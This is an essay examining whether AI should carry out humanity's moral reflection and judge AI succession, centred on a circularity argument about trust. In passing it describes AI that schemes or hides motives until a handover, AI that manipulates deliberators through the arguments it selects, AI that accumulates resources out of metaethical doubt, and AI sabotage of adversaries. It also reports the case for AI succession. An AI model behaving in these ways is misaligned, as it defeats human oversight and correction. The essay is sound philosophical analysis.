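# Relying on AI to decide whether AI should succeed humanity: the problem of circular trust

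## The long reflection, AI succession and the proposal to let AI do the reflecting

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity settles hard moral questions before it takes irreversible steps. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill popularized the idea, and their usual example of such a step is settling other star systems. Another would be AI succession, in which AI systems take over from humans in deciding how the long-term future goes. Some people think this would be good. Reflection by humans alone could take centuries, so several writers have proposed that AI systems do much of it. An AI might then tell humanity whether AI should succeed humanity.

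### The long reflection and the charge of stagnation

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord says humanity's first task is to reach existential security, where the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin is very low. That task is large, because he puts the total risk over the next hundred years at one in six, and the risk from AI alone at one in ten. The long reflection would come next, and people would take their time to work out which future is best before acting on the answer.

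MacAskill argues for waiting because people alive now are probably making serious moral mistakes without noticing. In 2018 interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he points to Aristotle, a brilliant and morally serious man who thought slavery justified because it allowed some people to have good lives. If Aristotle could be that wrong, we are probably making mistakes of similar size, and a civilisation that spread through the galaxy would take its mistakes along. Waiting would also use little of the time available, since humanity or its descendants may be around for billions of years, and ten thousand years is a thousandth of one per cent of a single billion.

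Estimates of how long the reflection should last vary widely. The reference entry *Long reflection* gives "centuries (or more)" for Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years for Greaves and colleagues, and perhaps a million for MacAskill. These figures are best read as claims about how much time the stakes would justify, since nobody has worked out how much time moral philosophy needs. More recently, in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea he calls viatopia. This is a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He still advises keeping options open.

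The main criticism is that such a period would mean stagnation. The economist Robin Hanson made it in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), and a forum thread, *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, reproduces the core of his argument. Hanson observes that small, ordinary choices are correlated across people and over time, and that within a few decades they add up to changes society could reverse only at enormous cost. Preventing such changes for centuries would require an authority that controls far more of ordinary life than one that only guards against nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson thinks this authority would amount to a world government. He argues that people who grew up under it would come to see a static world as the proper one, and that if ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it indefinitely.

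Ord had anticipated part of this. In passages that MichaelA quotes, he says that life and progress in most areas would carry on, much as they did through the Renaissance. Humanity need not finish reflecting before it acts, but it needs enough confidence in the broad shape of its aims before each step that might lock in a large part of the future. This answers the picture of ten billion people sitting in armchairs, but not quite Hanson's worry about changes that look harmless one at a time. One participant in the thread suggests a hard line only against changes that are irreversible even in principle. Another replies that reversal always depends on resources and coordination, so with enough of both, perhaps only extinction would count as irreversible. A third asks whether the rule would permit research on Alzheimer's disease but forbid treatments that stop ageing, a distinction that someone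 would have to draw and enforce.

Still, the objection is weaker if the period is shorter and fewer decisions are postponed. Hanson himself allows that people might slow change in a few limited areas for a limited time. Postponing one identifiable decision for a few years is far less demanding than halting change across a whole civilisation.

### AI succession as a case for reflection

At least some versions of AI succession look like such a decision. A successor is the AI system, or population of systems, that would inherit control. It could seize control by force, receive it from humans deliberately, or gain it gradually. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) describes a gradual route in which states grant digital minds economic and political rights, the digital minds multiply, and they eventually make nearly every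 decision. No single day marks the change, as when power passes from one human generation to the next. Even so, Bentham's Bulldog expects discrete choices along the way, such as whether to give AI systems control over the legal system, and reflection could inform those choices.

Some people already favour succession. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that humans would want it to replace them. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said there that he wanted AI to remain a tool. The newsletter version, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, adds that the organiser, AI market researcher Dan Faggella, told Carson he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

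Succession is a natural candidate for the long reflection partly because humans could not easily reverse it, since they would have given up the power to do so. A Forethought podcast episode on handing decisions to AI raises the question of whether humans should keep the option of resuming control or bind themselves in advance. If humans could cancel the arrangement whenever they liked, it would hardly be succession, because they would still have final authority.

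The other feature is that the merits of succession depend on moral questions that philosophers have not settled, including questions in population ethics. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay that defends a faster version of Ord's proposal, contrasts two leading theories. Totalism measures a population by its total welfare. Critical-level views subtract a threshold from each life's welfare before adding up the results. Suppose a successor creates a trillion minds, each with a welfare of 1, and the threshold is 2. The population's value is then plus one trillion under totalism but minus one trillion under the critical-level view. A successor that sincerely tried to do good could therefore cause immense harm by acting on the wrong theory.

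Successor quality is how good the future would be under a given successor. It has three parts, which can come apart.

The successor's values determine what it would try to bring about. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill says an AI that had displaced humanity might use the resources of space to make something worthless like paperclips, torture its enemies in simulations, or build an AI civilisation that flourishes on its own terms. He thinks humans might regard the last outcome as still pretty good.

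A successor needs competence as well as kindness, because even a kind one could lose everything through bad judgement. It might let rival groups use up resources in a race to claim them, or fail to stop a small faction from threatening everyone else. Bentham's Bulldog lists both among the problems that any future decision-maker will face.

The moral worth of the successor's own existence also matters, and it depends on whether the successor has a life that can go well or badly. A contributor to *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase "Disneyland with no children" as a world whose inhabitants appear to have very high welfare but in fact have none. How much this matters depends on who else exists. An unconscious successor could still preside over a good future if it looked after billions of happy humans, but if it had replaced them, that future would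 contain nothing of value on any view that locates value in experience.

People who argue about succession often have only one of these parts in mind. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who notes a strong and common intuition that we should be happy for our AI descendants. That intuition presumably assumes that their lives would be worth caring about, but it doesn't tell us how they would treat everyone else. The same post suggests that pessimists may be relying on the stereotype of an AI that wants only paperclips, which is a worry about values. Someone deciding about succession needs an answer on all three parts.

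### Why people want AI to do the reflecting

Answering such questions by human effort might take the centuries that Ord has in mind, and humanity may not have that long. A commenter on Hanson's article points out that, on most forecasts, whether human-level AI arrives will be settled within a century or two, so a reflection lasting several centuries might finish too late for its conclusions to matter. MacAskill writes in Forethought's *Viatopia* that the transition to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain, is beginning now.

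Governments could try to slow it down. In his Forethought essay on improving the future, MacAskill describes the obstacle as a prisoner's dilemma. If the United States goes slowly, China could go fast in the hope of leaping ahead, and each side has reason to break an agreement before the other notices. He also sees grounds for hope, because leaders who are currently on top would not want to gamble on an upheaval, and neither side could easily hide a sudden acceleration. So a slowdown may be feasible, but a plan that needs it to last several centuries would be hard to carry out.

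The alternative is to speed up the reflection. *For A Deep Reflection* claims that at some point AI-assisted reflection might achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand. It cites falling computing costs and improving AI, which are reasons to expect cheap and abundant reasoning, but less clearly reasons to expect good moral reasoning. A reader's comment on the essay points out that any step of reasoning may be wrong, so the more steps a thinker takes before checking against the world, the more likely a disastrous mistake becomes. As an invented example, if each step in an argument has a 99 per cent chance of being sound, and errors are independent and go uncorrected, a hundred-step argument has only about a 37 per cent chance of being sound throughout. Human philosophers face the same problem, but an AI that works through a thousand years of argument between human checks takes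 many more steps unsupervised.

### Three forms of delegated reflection

Proposals of this kind differ in how much they leave to the reflecting AI, the system that does some or all of the reflection for humans. Its verdict is its answer to whether AI succession should go ahead. Humans might treat the verdict as advice, as a forecast of their own opinion, or as the final decision.

An AI adviser supplies arguments, and humans judge them. If a citizens' assembly had to decide whether digital minds should be able to vote, the AI would set out the best considerations on each side, answer questions and perhaps point to a case nobody had thought of. The members would then decide. MacAskill favoured something close to this in the 2018 interviews. AI agents would do moral philosophy and might create new moral experiences for people to learn from, but humans would keep the judgements of right and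 wrong or hand them to AI only gradually. He thought that telling a very capable AI to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do", although he has some sympathy for the view that there are moral truths to find.

If AI acts as an adviser, much still depends on the humans who judge its advice. MacAskill warns in his Forethought essay that AI could produce sophisticated-seeming arguments for false claims, leaving people unsure which systems to trust, though he guesses that society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much. *The Long (Self-)Correction* is more pessimistic about human judgment. It disputes the assumption that people have mainly lacked time to think, and doubts that sincere AI help with the thinking would be enough.

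A simulator predicts what human deliberators would conclude. Bentham's Bulldog gives an example for the case where there are no moral facts to discover. Suppose that after ideal reflection 50 per cent of humans would be totalists, 30 per cent would hold a person-affecting view (roughly, that an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody), and 20 per cent would accept a critical-level theory. The AI would then decide as though a parliament with those shares of seats were voting. Its decision would depend on these percentages, but no one could check whether the AI had them right, because they describe the result of a reflection that never took place.

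An autonomous AI philosopher reaches its own conclusions, and humans adopt them on its word. It might conclude, for example, that distant galaxies should go to a strange kind of digital mind with an enormous capacity for joy, and humans would let it proceed even if they could not follow the reasoning or were unmoved by it. Bentham's Bulldog mainly recommends this form, arguing that AI could be more virtuous, more capable and faster than human decision-makers. Before any handover, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that the AI has no hidden motives, a record of good decisions on smaller matters such as running a company, and some test of philosophical ability, perhaps a survey asking professional philosophers whether the AI surpasses the best humans in their field.

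In practice the boundaries between these roles would blur. If an AI adviser's arguments ran to a million pages, readers could do little except accept or reject the summary, so to them the adviser would effectively be an autonomous philosopher.

### What it means for a reflecting AI to be faithful

An AI that reflects on humanity's behalf, whatever its form, has to be faithful, meaning that it reaches the conclusions humans would reach if they did the reflecting themselves under conditions they accept. The conditions matter because they may affect the outcome. MacAskill's list of plausible improvements includes more time, better empirical knowledge, greater intelligence and more empathy. Most people would presumably refuse conditions that involved threats or brainwashing.

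A reflecting AI can be faithful to people without agreeing with their present opinions. In Aristotle's Athens, an AI that simply reported what the citizens believed would have endorsed slavery. But if those citizens would have come to reject slavery after centuries of thought, with slaves among those doing the thinking, a faithful AI would have told them that slavery was wrong, and most of them would have thought it was broken. *For A Deep Reflection* gives a modern example, suggesting that people today might carry factory farming into space. So a reflecting AI that contradicts its users is not necessarily unfaithful, and one that agrees with them about everything may only be flattering them.

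An AI could faithfully work out what humans would want on reflection and still be wrong about what is good. The Forethought podcast episode distinguishes an AI told to do what is objectively good from an AI told to do what humans would want on reflection, and its guest leans towards the former. If there are moral truths that human reflection would miss, a faithful AI would miss them too. The two instructions may differ little in practice, since on many philosophical views, as Bentham's Bulldog points out, what is objectively valuable is whatever we would want if we were ideally reflective. An AI that claimed to know moral truths humans could never come to accept would also need more trust than a faithful one, with less evidence to justify it.

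To rely on a reflecting AI's verdict about AI succession, people must already believe that the AI represents human values faithfully. But whether AI can do this is much of what they wanted to learn from the reflection.

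## The circularity argument, premise by premise

Written out in steps, this difficulty is the circularity argument:

1. Humanity should not decide on AI succession before it has reflected.
2. A reflecting AI's verdict gives people a reason to act only if they have reason to think the AI is faithful.
3. To have that reason, people must already have settled much of what the reflection was meant to settle.
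4. So the only people who can rely on the verdict are people who hardly need it.

Premise 3 is the most contentious, but the first two also need some defence.

### Premise 1: reflection before the decision

The case for premise 1 is that succession would be hard to undo and that its merits depend on unsettled moral questions. People who don't yet know what the best future looks like are also badly placed to choose who should build it.

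Bentham's Bulldog objects that leaving power with humans may be just as hard to reverse, since humans have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. Uncertainty might then count against keeping power as much as against handing it over. But humans who keep power can still hand it over later, whereas once they have given it up, they can get it back only if the successor cooperates. Bentham's Bulldog would ideally keep a legal route back, something like a constitutional convention, at least if the handover came early.

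The objection does show that waiting carries a risk. A temporary ban on voting by digital minds might become permanent, and then the delay would have settled the question. Premise 1 withstands the objection only if the reflection leaves both answers open.

### Premise 2: "only if"

The words "only if" in premise 2 make it a necessary condition that we have some reason to think the AI is faithful. This seems right for a bare verdict. If a stranger hands you an envelope with "yes" written inside, you learn nothing about AI succession, and you learn no more from a "yes" given by an AI you know nothing about.

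An AI adviser, however, gives arguments as well as an answer. A mathematician who checks every line of a proof doesn't need to trust whoever wrote it. If people could check the AI's case for succession in the same way, they could act on the argument without trusting the AI.

Moral arguments are rarely like that. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares ethics with forecasting. People can test a forecasting method on short-run predictions or on older ones whose outcomes they know, but they never get this kind of feedback in ethics. Even if philosophers reach a consensus, it could be wrong. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith describes human reflection as a comparatively weak way to evaluate conceptual work. An AI might give ten sound considerations in favour of succession and leave out an eleventh that outweighs them. Readers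 could check all ten and would still be trusting the AI to have left nothing out.

A faithful AI could still be wrong about what is good, so faithfulness may not be the right requirement. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad find it "far from obvious" that AI should be aligned with human preferences, and point out that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. We could amend premise 2 to "faithful, or reliable about what is good", but people would then need some way to recognise that kind of reliability in an AI.

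Bentham's Bulldog raises this problem, asking how anyone would know whether the things an AI endorses on reflection are objectively valuable or merely things the AI likes, and proposes asking the AI once people have some assurance of its philosophical aptitude. This proposal depends on how people could get that assurance, which is the subject of premise 3.

Reasons also come in degrees. Slight evidence of faithfulness gives a slight reason to act, which might be enough for a reversible experiment but far too little for succession. Whether a weaker kind of trust would be enough for reflection alone is a separate question.

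### Premise 3: "much of"

Premise 3 depends on the words "much of". With "all of" instead, it would be false, because nobody needs to know whether AI should succeed humanity in order to test whether an AI reasons as humans do. With "some of", it would be true but harmless. A thermometer is still useful even though anyone who tests it already knows that boiling water is hotter than ice.

One reason to accept the premise is that people delegate reflection because they can't do it well enough or fast enough themselves. The same difficulty arises in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* puts it bluntly: if the AI researcher is smarter than you, and you don't yet know how to align AI, you can't trust that its work is good. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, an interview with the computer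 engineer Wei Dai, likewise asks whether people must solve metaphilosophy, the problem of what philosophy is and how to do it well, before they can trust AIs on the long-run future.

Carlsmith's account of philosophy helps explain why the problem is hard. Philosophers often take a concept that works in familiar cases and try to extend it to unfamiliar ones. His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People could extend the same moral practices in several ways and get different answers, perhaps none of them objectively correct. They may still care that the extension is done in their own way, although they can't say exactly what that way is, and it may differ from person to person. So an AI could agree with humans about every familiar case and still disagree with them about digital minds. To judge whether the AI was extending their values faithfully, people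 would need to know something about how they would extend those values themselves, which is one of the things they wanted to learn from the reflection.

Good behaviour so far may not be enough either. *Evaluating stability of unreflective alignment* distinguishes alignment that is meant to survive an AI's reflection on its own values from alignment that is not. The second kind may hold up to a certain amount of reflection and then fail. An AI whose record covers an hour's thought about ethics would be starting the equivalent of centuries of such thought, and we might learn little from that record about the views it would end up with.

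A natural reply is that judging philosophy is easier than doing it. Bentham's Bulldog observes in *Can AI do philosophy?* that it is easier to recognize the moral philosopher Derek Parfit's work as excellent than to match it. Human philosophers could therefore grade an AI on the quality of its reasoning without requiring particular conclusions. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* accepts that graders have an advantage but suggests that it may be small. In 2021, people who watched Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagree about how fast AI would take off were thoroughly confused about which of them was right.

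Bentham's Bulldog, who wants humans to hand over to AI, also makes two concessions. The first is that the ideal Kantian may be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the ideal utilitarian. In that case, a test of skill could not show which of two equally skilled AIs would reach the conclusions humans would reach. The second, which is close to premise 3, is that designing a reliable method for answering unverifiable questions might require already being able to answer some of them.

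Carlsmith probably gives the best reply. He thinks people need to take the next few steps well. In his view, the big philosophical questions matter a great deal for the future, but people don't have to solve them now, or even know what procedure would solve them. This is convincing when the next step is to have an AI follow instructions on a modest task, but less so when it is a verdict on succession, because Carlsmith also thinks AIs must meet a higher standard of human-likeness where a decision has existential stakes and depends on subtle philosophy.

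Carlsmith expects one such problem to arise early, because any advanced AI that helps people think will be in a position to manipulate them. When humans cannot understand its methods, deciding what counts as manipulation means extending an ethical concept to unfamiliar cases. To know whether an AI had helped them reflect or had merely led them to its own conclusion, people would have to trust somebody's answer to that ethical question. Carlsmith's reply therefore reduces what people must settle in advance but does not eliminate it.

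We can see how much remains by taking the main questions for the reflection one at a time. The entries below are judgements, and a reader could reasonably place one or two of them differently.

| Question for the reflection | Does judging faithfulness presuppose an answer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What are human values? | In part | A judge must know enough about people's values, and about how they would extend them, to notice a departure. The final conclusions can stay open. |
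| Which conflicts among those values matter? | In part | A judge needs a view on whose reflection counts and on how to combine the results if people would still disagree. Who is right in each dispute can stay open. |
| Are AIs conscious? | Not at all, with one possible exception | An AI could work out what humans would conclude about machine consciousness without being conscious. The exception arises if a mind without feelings cannot grasp some moral questions. |
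| Which theory of population ethics is right? | Not at all | A judge can ask whether the AI weighs the theories as careful humans would, without knowing which theory would win. |
| Do AIs hold our values? | In full for an autonomous AI philosopher, in part for a simulator | The philosopher's conclusions depend on its own values. A simulator has to report human values accurately, but need not share them. |

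Bentham's Bulldog raises the exception about consciousness, conceding that an AI that can't feel pleasure or pain might not see why pleasure is good and pain is bad. One answer is that AIs trained on human writing will pick up human intuitions anyway. That may be enough for faithfulness, much as a deaf historian can accurately report what critics thought of a symphony. The other answer is to have conscious AIs do the reflecting. But people would first have to know which AIs are conscious, so they would again need an answer in advance.

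The answer in the last row also applies only to the reflecting AI. If the successor would be a different system, people could be certain that the reflecting AI shared their values and still know nothing about the successor's values.

The table supports a narrower version of premise 3. Judging faithfulness presupposes a good deal about human values and how the AI relates to them, but little about population ethics and perhaps nothing about consciousness. Successor quality depends heavily on both of the latter. People who had established that an AI was faithful might still have no idea whether a trillion mildly happy digital minds would improve the future, or whether those minds would be happy at all. They would still badly need the verdict, so "hardly" in step 4 is too strong.

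### Would the guardian of a long reflection already know the answer?

The forum commenter steven0461 asks what it would take to protect a long reflection carried out by humans. Something would have to shield the world from influences that spoil the reflection, such as existential disasters, without blocking influences that improve it. steven0461 guesses that any intelligence able to do this would already understand how to extrapolate human values. If so, it could take many shortcuts to the final answer, and nobody would need to run the reflection in real life.

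The commenter imagines someone complaining that it is unfair to have less influence over humanity's reflection just because they hate posting on Facebook. If the guardian constantly corrects for differences like this, the long reflection becomes a performance of coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. If it doesn't, something as arbitrary as who enjoys posting might decide the long-term future.

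This gives premise 3 some support, because a judge of faithfulness needs a view about which conditions for reflection humans would accept, including whether people who hate Facebook deserve compensation. That is a moral question, and we might well expect a reflection on human values to settle it.

But the remark is about what the guardian would know, while premise 3 is about what people must know before they can trust the guardian. Passengers can have good reason to trust a pilot without being able to fly. People can also choose a fair procedure without knowing its result, as when a court excludes forced confessions before anyone knows whether the defendant is guilty. A guardian with modest aims might also need much less understanding than steven0461 supposes. It could stop asteroids and engineered pandemics and leave quarrels about Facebook to humans, although it would then run the risk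 that steven0461 describes.

If the guess is right, it is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants AI to do the reflecting, because an AI able to protect a long reflection could also shorten it. But people would still have to recognise such an AI when they had one, so the remark supports the "in part" answers in the first two rows of the table but not a change to "in full".

### Regress, conflict of interest and fallibility

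People could distrust an AI's verdict for reasons unrelated to circularity. Separating these reasons is useful because a remedy for one may not address the others.

Circularity is a problem even if the reflecting AI is never wrong and has no stake in the outcome because the successor would be a different system. It also arises without a second AI to check the first. People can test the AI's faithfulness only by comparing its account of what humanity would conclude with what humanity would in fact conclude. They consulted the AI because they didn't know what humanity would conclude, so they have no reason to believe its account, even though it is correct.

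A regress arises when every checker needs another checker. AI A might have a certificate of faithfulness from AI B, which has one from AI C, and so on without end. No system appears twice in the chain, so no system vouches for itself. But even if every system is flawless and indifferent to the result, people never get a reason to trust A. Bentham's Bulldog also proposes a chain of AI assessors, but human philosophers assess the first AIs, so the chain has a starting point.

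When an AI has a conflict of interest, people may still have plenty of independent evidence about its reliability. Suppose thousands of outside tests have shown that it reports human conclusions accurately whenever it has nothing to gain, and people then ask it whether it should inherit control. It knows the right answer, and they have good evidence of this, but it also has a motive to give a different one.

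Wei Dai's post *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* suggests how an AI might acquire a stake of its own. Metaethics, the study of what values are, remains unsettled, so a philosophically competent AI should doubt whether serving human values is right. It might therefore gather resources for itself until it had worked out what to do with them. A commenter wonders whether the work could be split between systems, so that the one doing philosophy had no sense of self to act on. That might remove the conflict of interest, but people would still have to check whether its philosophy was faithful.

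Ordinary fallibility is the most familiar worry. Suppose an AI predicts how citizens' assemblies will vote on new roads, and people have checked its last 100 predictions against the actual votes and found 95 correct. The AI gains nothing from any result, and the votes show whether it was right, so no further checker is needed. Its next prediction may still be wrong, but people can allow for a failure rate of about one in twenty.

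They can estimate that rate only because the votes take place. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues discuss tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that AI agents could make systematic errors on these tasks that nobody detects, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage anything. A reflecting AI would face many tasks like this, and people might be unable to catch its mistakes without already having the answers they had asked it to find.

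## Does reflecting for us require as much trust as succeeding us?

One reply to the circularity argument is that advising people about who should rule is a smaller job than ruling, so it should require less trust. People could first establish enough trust to use an AI's advice, and only later ask whether any AI deserves the trust needed to rule. Relying on AI would then be only partly circular. This reply works for most questions, but it is weakest for succession itself.

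### What each role demands

Suppose a country is deciding whether AI systems should take over its courts. An AI adviser writes the case for and the case against, and a human commission reads both. The adviser could have strange values and still be useful, just as a barrister who thinks the client is guilty can still argue well. It has to be capable enough to find points the commission would have missed. It also must not select or phrase its arguments to steer the commission toward the answer the adviser prefers.

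A simulator might report that after ten years of debate, 70 per cent of citizens would oppose AI courts. The commission would then have no argument to check, so it would have to trust that the forecast is accurate and that the AI is reporting it honestly. But the AI still wouldn't need to share the citizens' values, just as a pollster can correctly predict a win for a party she detests.

If people treat the AI's answers as final, its judgement has to be good as well, because nobody checks its conclusions. Even then, it only has to be right when people consult it. If it approves AI courts and they go badly, the country can bring back human judges and stop consulting the AI.

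An AI that holds power permanently has to keep judging well, including on questions that nobody had thought of at the handover, and nobody will be able to remove it. An AI that only reflects for us would have done its job once it gave one excellent verdict, even if its judgment broke down afterwards. If the same thing happened to a successor after a year of governing well, it would be a catastrophe.

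The trust people need depends on how much they can check before they act and how much they can undo afterwards. With AI courts they can do some of both, but with succession they can undo very little. If an adviser persuades humanity to hand the galaxy to the wrong successor, the mistake is as permanent as if the adviser had made the decision itself. For this one question, people must trust an adviser nearly as strongly as they would a successor, but about fewer things. The adviser must be honest and well informed about the system that would rule, but it doesn't need to be a good ruler itself or have a life worth living.

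### Six conditions for a handover

Bentham's Bulldog lists six conditions that AIs should meet before they take over most critical decisions. The first two columns below summarise them, and the third is a judgement about how far each applies to an adviser.

| Condition | What it requires before a handover | Does an adviser need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AI has no scheming motives, either from good behaviour when it could have misbehaved or from research into its internal workings | Yes. An adviser with a hidden aim can pursue it through what it tells people. |
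| Philosophical aptitude | A genuine interest in moral truth, some moral views that people don't hold, and a willingness to change its mind | In part. It needs the skill but not moral views of its own. |
| No lock-in | Values that can change in response to new evidence | Hardly. Humans still decide, so the adviser's values can stay fixed, unless everyone relies on the same adviser. |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons | No. A sound argument is still sound if the adviser argues the opposite tomorrow. |
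| Intelligence | Immense cognitive superiority before it takes over most decisions | In part. It must notice what people miss, but a much cleverer adviser may be harder to check. |
| Testing | Good low-stakes decisions, then a period in which humans make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI | In part. People should test its advice, but it needs no record of being in charge. |

Of the six requirements, only alignment applies in full to an AI adviser, and it may well be the hardest to establish. Advising therefore has fewer requirements than succession, but meeting them may still be difficult. As the last row shows, Bentham's Bulldog's own plan has AI advise before it rules. This is sensible, although a scheming AI would have a strong incentive to give excellent advice until the handover.

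Bentham's Bulldog wants AI to do more than advise, because letting humans overrule a wiser AI would be like giving an amateur a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Humans might also be too slow, and they would probably ignore advice they disliked, such as a recommendation to take wild animal suffering seriously.

The chess comparison works only if we already know who the better player is. We know Carlsen is better because he wins games, but moral philosophy has no comparable test. A veto can also be worth having even if the AI is usually right. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI is right in 95 of 100 recommendations, and humans block 40 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. The veto then blocks 38 good decisions and 3 bad ones. It is worthwhile only if a bad decision does about 13 times as much harm as a good one does good. Few everyday decisions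 have such uneven stakes, but succession might, since it is much easier to postpone than to undo.

### Christiano and Dai on toasters and textbooks

Paul Christiano and Wei Dai discussed at length online whether an AI can help people reflect without sharing the values they would reach by reflecting. Dai began with two ways people might become confident that an AI reasons well. With a "white-box" understanding, they would have a formal definition of good reasoning, and know why it was correct and why the AI's method came close to it. With a "black-box" understanding, they would define good reasoning as whatever a group of humans would conclude in a safe and supportive environment, and show that the AI's conclusions were similar enough.

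The black-box standard is almost the same as faithfulness, and Dai doubted anyone could show that an AI met it. Nobody can collect data on where a very long philosophical discussion would end. Even if an AI matched humans on every question people could test, it might differ from them on unusual ones.

Christiano replied that an aligned AI has to be competent and help humans stay in control of it while they reflect in whatever way they prefer, but it doesn't have to share the preferences they would have after reflecting. On this view, one AI could help both a monastery and a humanist society think about ethics without settling which was right. Christiano thought people could test competence empirically. He admitted that harmful influence is hard to define, but showing that a process avoids it seemed easier to him than showing that the process reasons correctly.

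Dai wasn't sure that competence was so easy to separate from values. If an AI can't work out what someone would value on reflection, it lacks an ability, and it may lack others too. This objection is stronger when the job is helping people with moral reflection than when the job is surgery. It would be weak for surgery, since a surgeon can be excellent and have no idea what her patients would think about population ethics.

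Christiano then asked whether he could reasonably use a toaster that a less capable engineer designed while he watched, if it does make toast. Surely he could, even though he has no theory of toaster design and a different breakfast might slightly change how he thinks that day. He asked the same about a textbook on relativity. If people needed a theory of good reasoning before they let anything affect their thoughts, they could never read such a book.

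Dai answered that people have plenty of experience with toasters and with textbooks by human authors, and know that these rarely derail anyone's thinking permanently, but have no comparable experience with AI that helps them deliberate. A subtle mistake in a textbook also does little harm when nobody can exploit it, but future readers may share the world with superintelligent AIs that could.

A remark by Christiano also counts against relying too much on checks. Dai had suggested that an AI could safely use an untrusted program to solve logical problems, at least for some purposes, because it could verify each solution. Christiano answered that solutions from an arbitrarily powerful adversary "don't seem safe for anything". The likely reason is that a problem may have many correct solutions, and the adversary chooses which one you get. If you asked such a program for a school timetable without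 clashes, it could give you one that has no clashes but leaves the room with the safe unattended at noon on Fridays. Dai suggested codebreaking as an exception, presumably because it has only one correct answer. Moral arguments are more like timetables. There may be hundreds of sound ones about AI succession, and whoever chooses the twenty that people read has a lot of influence.

Christiano seems right that an AI can help people reflect without sharing their eventual values, so they don't need to know beforehand where their reflection would end. They still need to know which kinds of influence would leave them in control of it, and that is partly a moral question.

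### Leaving the long-run questions to humans

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny suggest a similar division of labour in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 essay from Redwood Research. AIs would do nearly all the work of making later AIs safe, protecting the world from other dangers, and deciding strategy. Humans would keep "longer-run values-loaded decision making", such as how to govern Earth and what to do with the resources of space. The AIs would also stay corrigible, accepting correction from some group of humans or human-run institution. Greenblatt and Stastny write mainly about what to do in a rush, and they recommend buying more time if possible.

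Under this plan, people don't ask an AI whether AI should succeed humanity, so they avoid the circularity. But they must still trust the AIs that do the safety work. Redwood Research wants these AIs to be wise and aligned even on confusing conceptual tasks that humans can't check, some of them heavily philosophical. Under full deference, as the essay defines it, humans can also no longer contain an AI that turns out to be badly misaligned. They must therefore trust its alignment about as much as they would trust a successor's, even though they officially keep the final say over the long-run future.

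The division between safety and values may also be hard to maintain. The essay mentions sabotaging foreign adversaries as one way for AIs to buy time. Suppose an AI does this to gain six months for safety research. That strategic decision may also determine which countries will have a say in governing Earth. AIs may therefore settle some of the questions reserved for humans by accident, before humans consider them.

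The plan therefore postpones much of the problem of circular trust, which is worth doing if people use the time to find better ways of testing AI. Greenblatt and Stastny also describe a partial version that looks safer, in which people trust AIs on some tasks while doing other tasks themselves or keeping the AIs under control. They hope early AIs would make later ones more trustworthy, a "basin of good deference", but people would still have to judge whether to trust the first generation.

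### Arguments that convince and arguments nobody can finish

Leaving the decision to humans helps only if they can tell a good argument from one that merely convinces them. Dai has warned for years that AI could be worse at philosophy than at other subjects, partly because philosophy lacks the data and quick feedback that training needs. AI might even slow philosophy down if it is better at making bad ideas, possibly including the user's own, sound plausible than at finding good ones.

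People who consult different AIs may also get different advice. Dai wonders what Elon Musk hears about philosophy from Grok, his company's model. If half of a citizens' assembly used one AI adviser and half used another, each half might check its adviser's arguments carefully and find no mistake, yet the two halves might disagree more than when they started.

More thorough advice may not solve the problem. One philosopher who now works on AI safety hopes for assistants that would set out every serious view on a question, the objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Dai objects that this tree of arguments grows exponentially, and that nobody knows how much of it people must explore to settle a question.

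Some rough arithmetic supports Dai. If every argument gets three serious replies, ten rounds of replies produce almost 90,000 arguments. Reading them full time, at five minutes each, would take nearly four years. Twenty rounds would produce more than five billion arguments. An AI would have to decide which parts to show people, and they could check only a sample of the rest. Sampling can catch general carelessness well, but a reader who checks 100 of the 90,000 arguments at random has only about one chance in 900 of finding a single decisive objection that the AI left out.

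Even people who have read the same arguments often disagree about the conclusion, as philosophers do. Dai expects many people to be tempted to let AI draw the conclusion for them, particularly if new technology keeps raising urgent questions. They would then give the AI the final word without the evidence that role requires.

### Can training for alignment damage an AI's philosophy?

An adviser needs both alignment and philosophical skill, and Dai suspects that training for one may harm the other. The argument starts from the earlier point that a philosophically competent AI can't be sure it is right to serve human values. If there is an objective morality, it may sometimes require an AI to do something other than serve humans. Or perhaps an AI's real values are those it would hold after its own reflection, which might not match any human's. Nobody has good enough arguments to dismiss either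 possibility.

Dai describes several ways training might cover up the doubt. An AI might adopt a firm belief that there are no moral facts, since this fits best with serving humans. It might say it is uncertain about ethics in general but never apply that uncertainty to its own values. Or it might keep its doubts and hide them.

Suppose people ask an AI whether a wiser and happier civilisation of digital minds would have a better claim to the future than humanity. If the AI's training punished every answer that put something above human interests, it will probably say no, and its answer will tell people very little. An AI trained to favour human control could be just as unfaithful as one that favours succession because it wants power, though we usually worry only about the latter.

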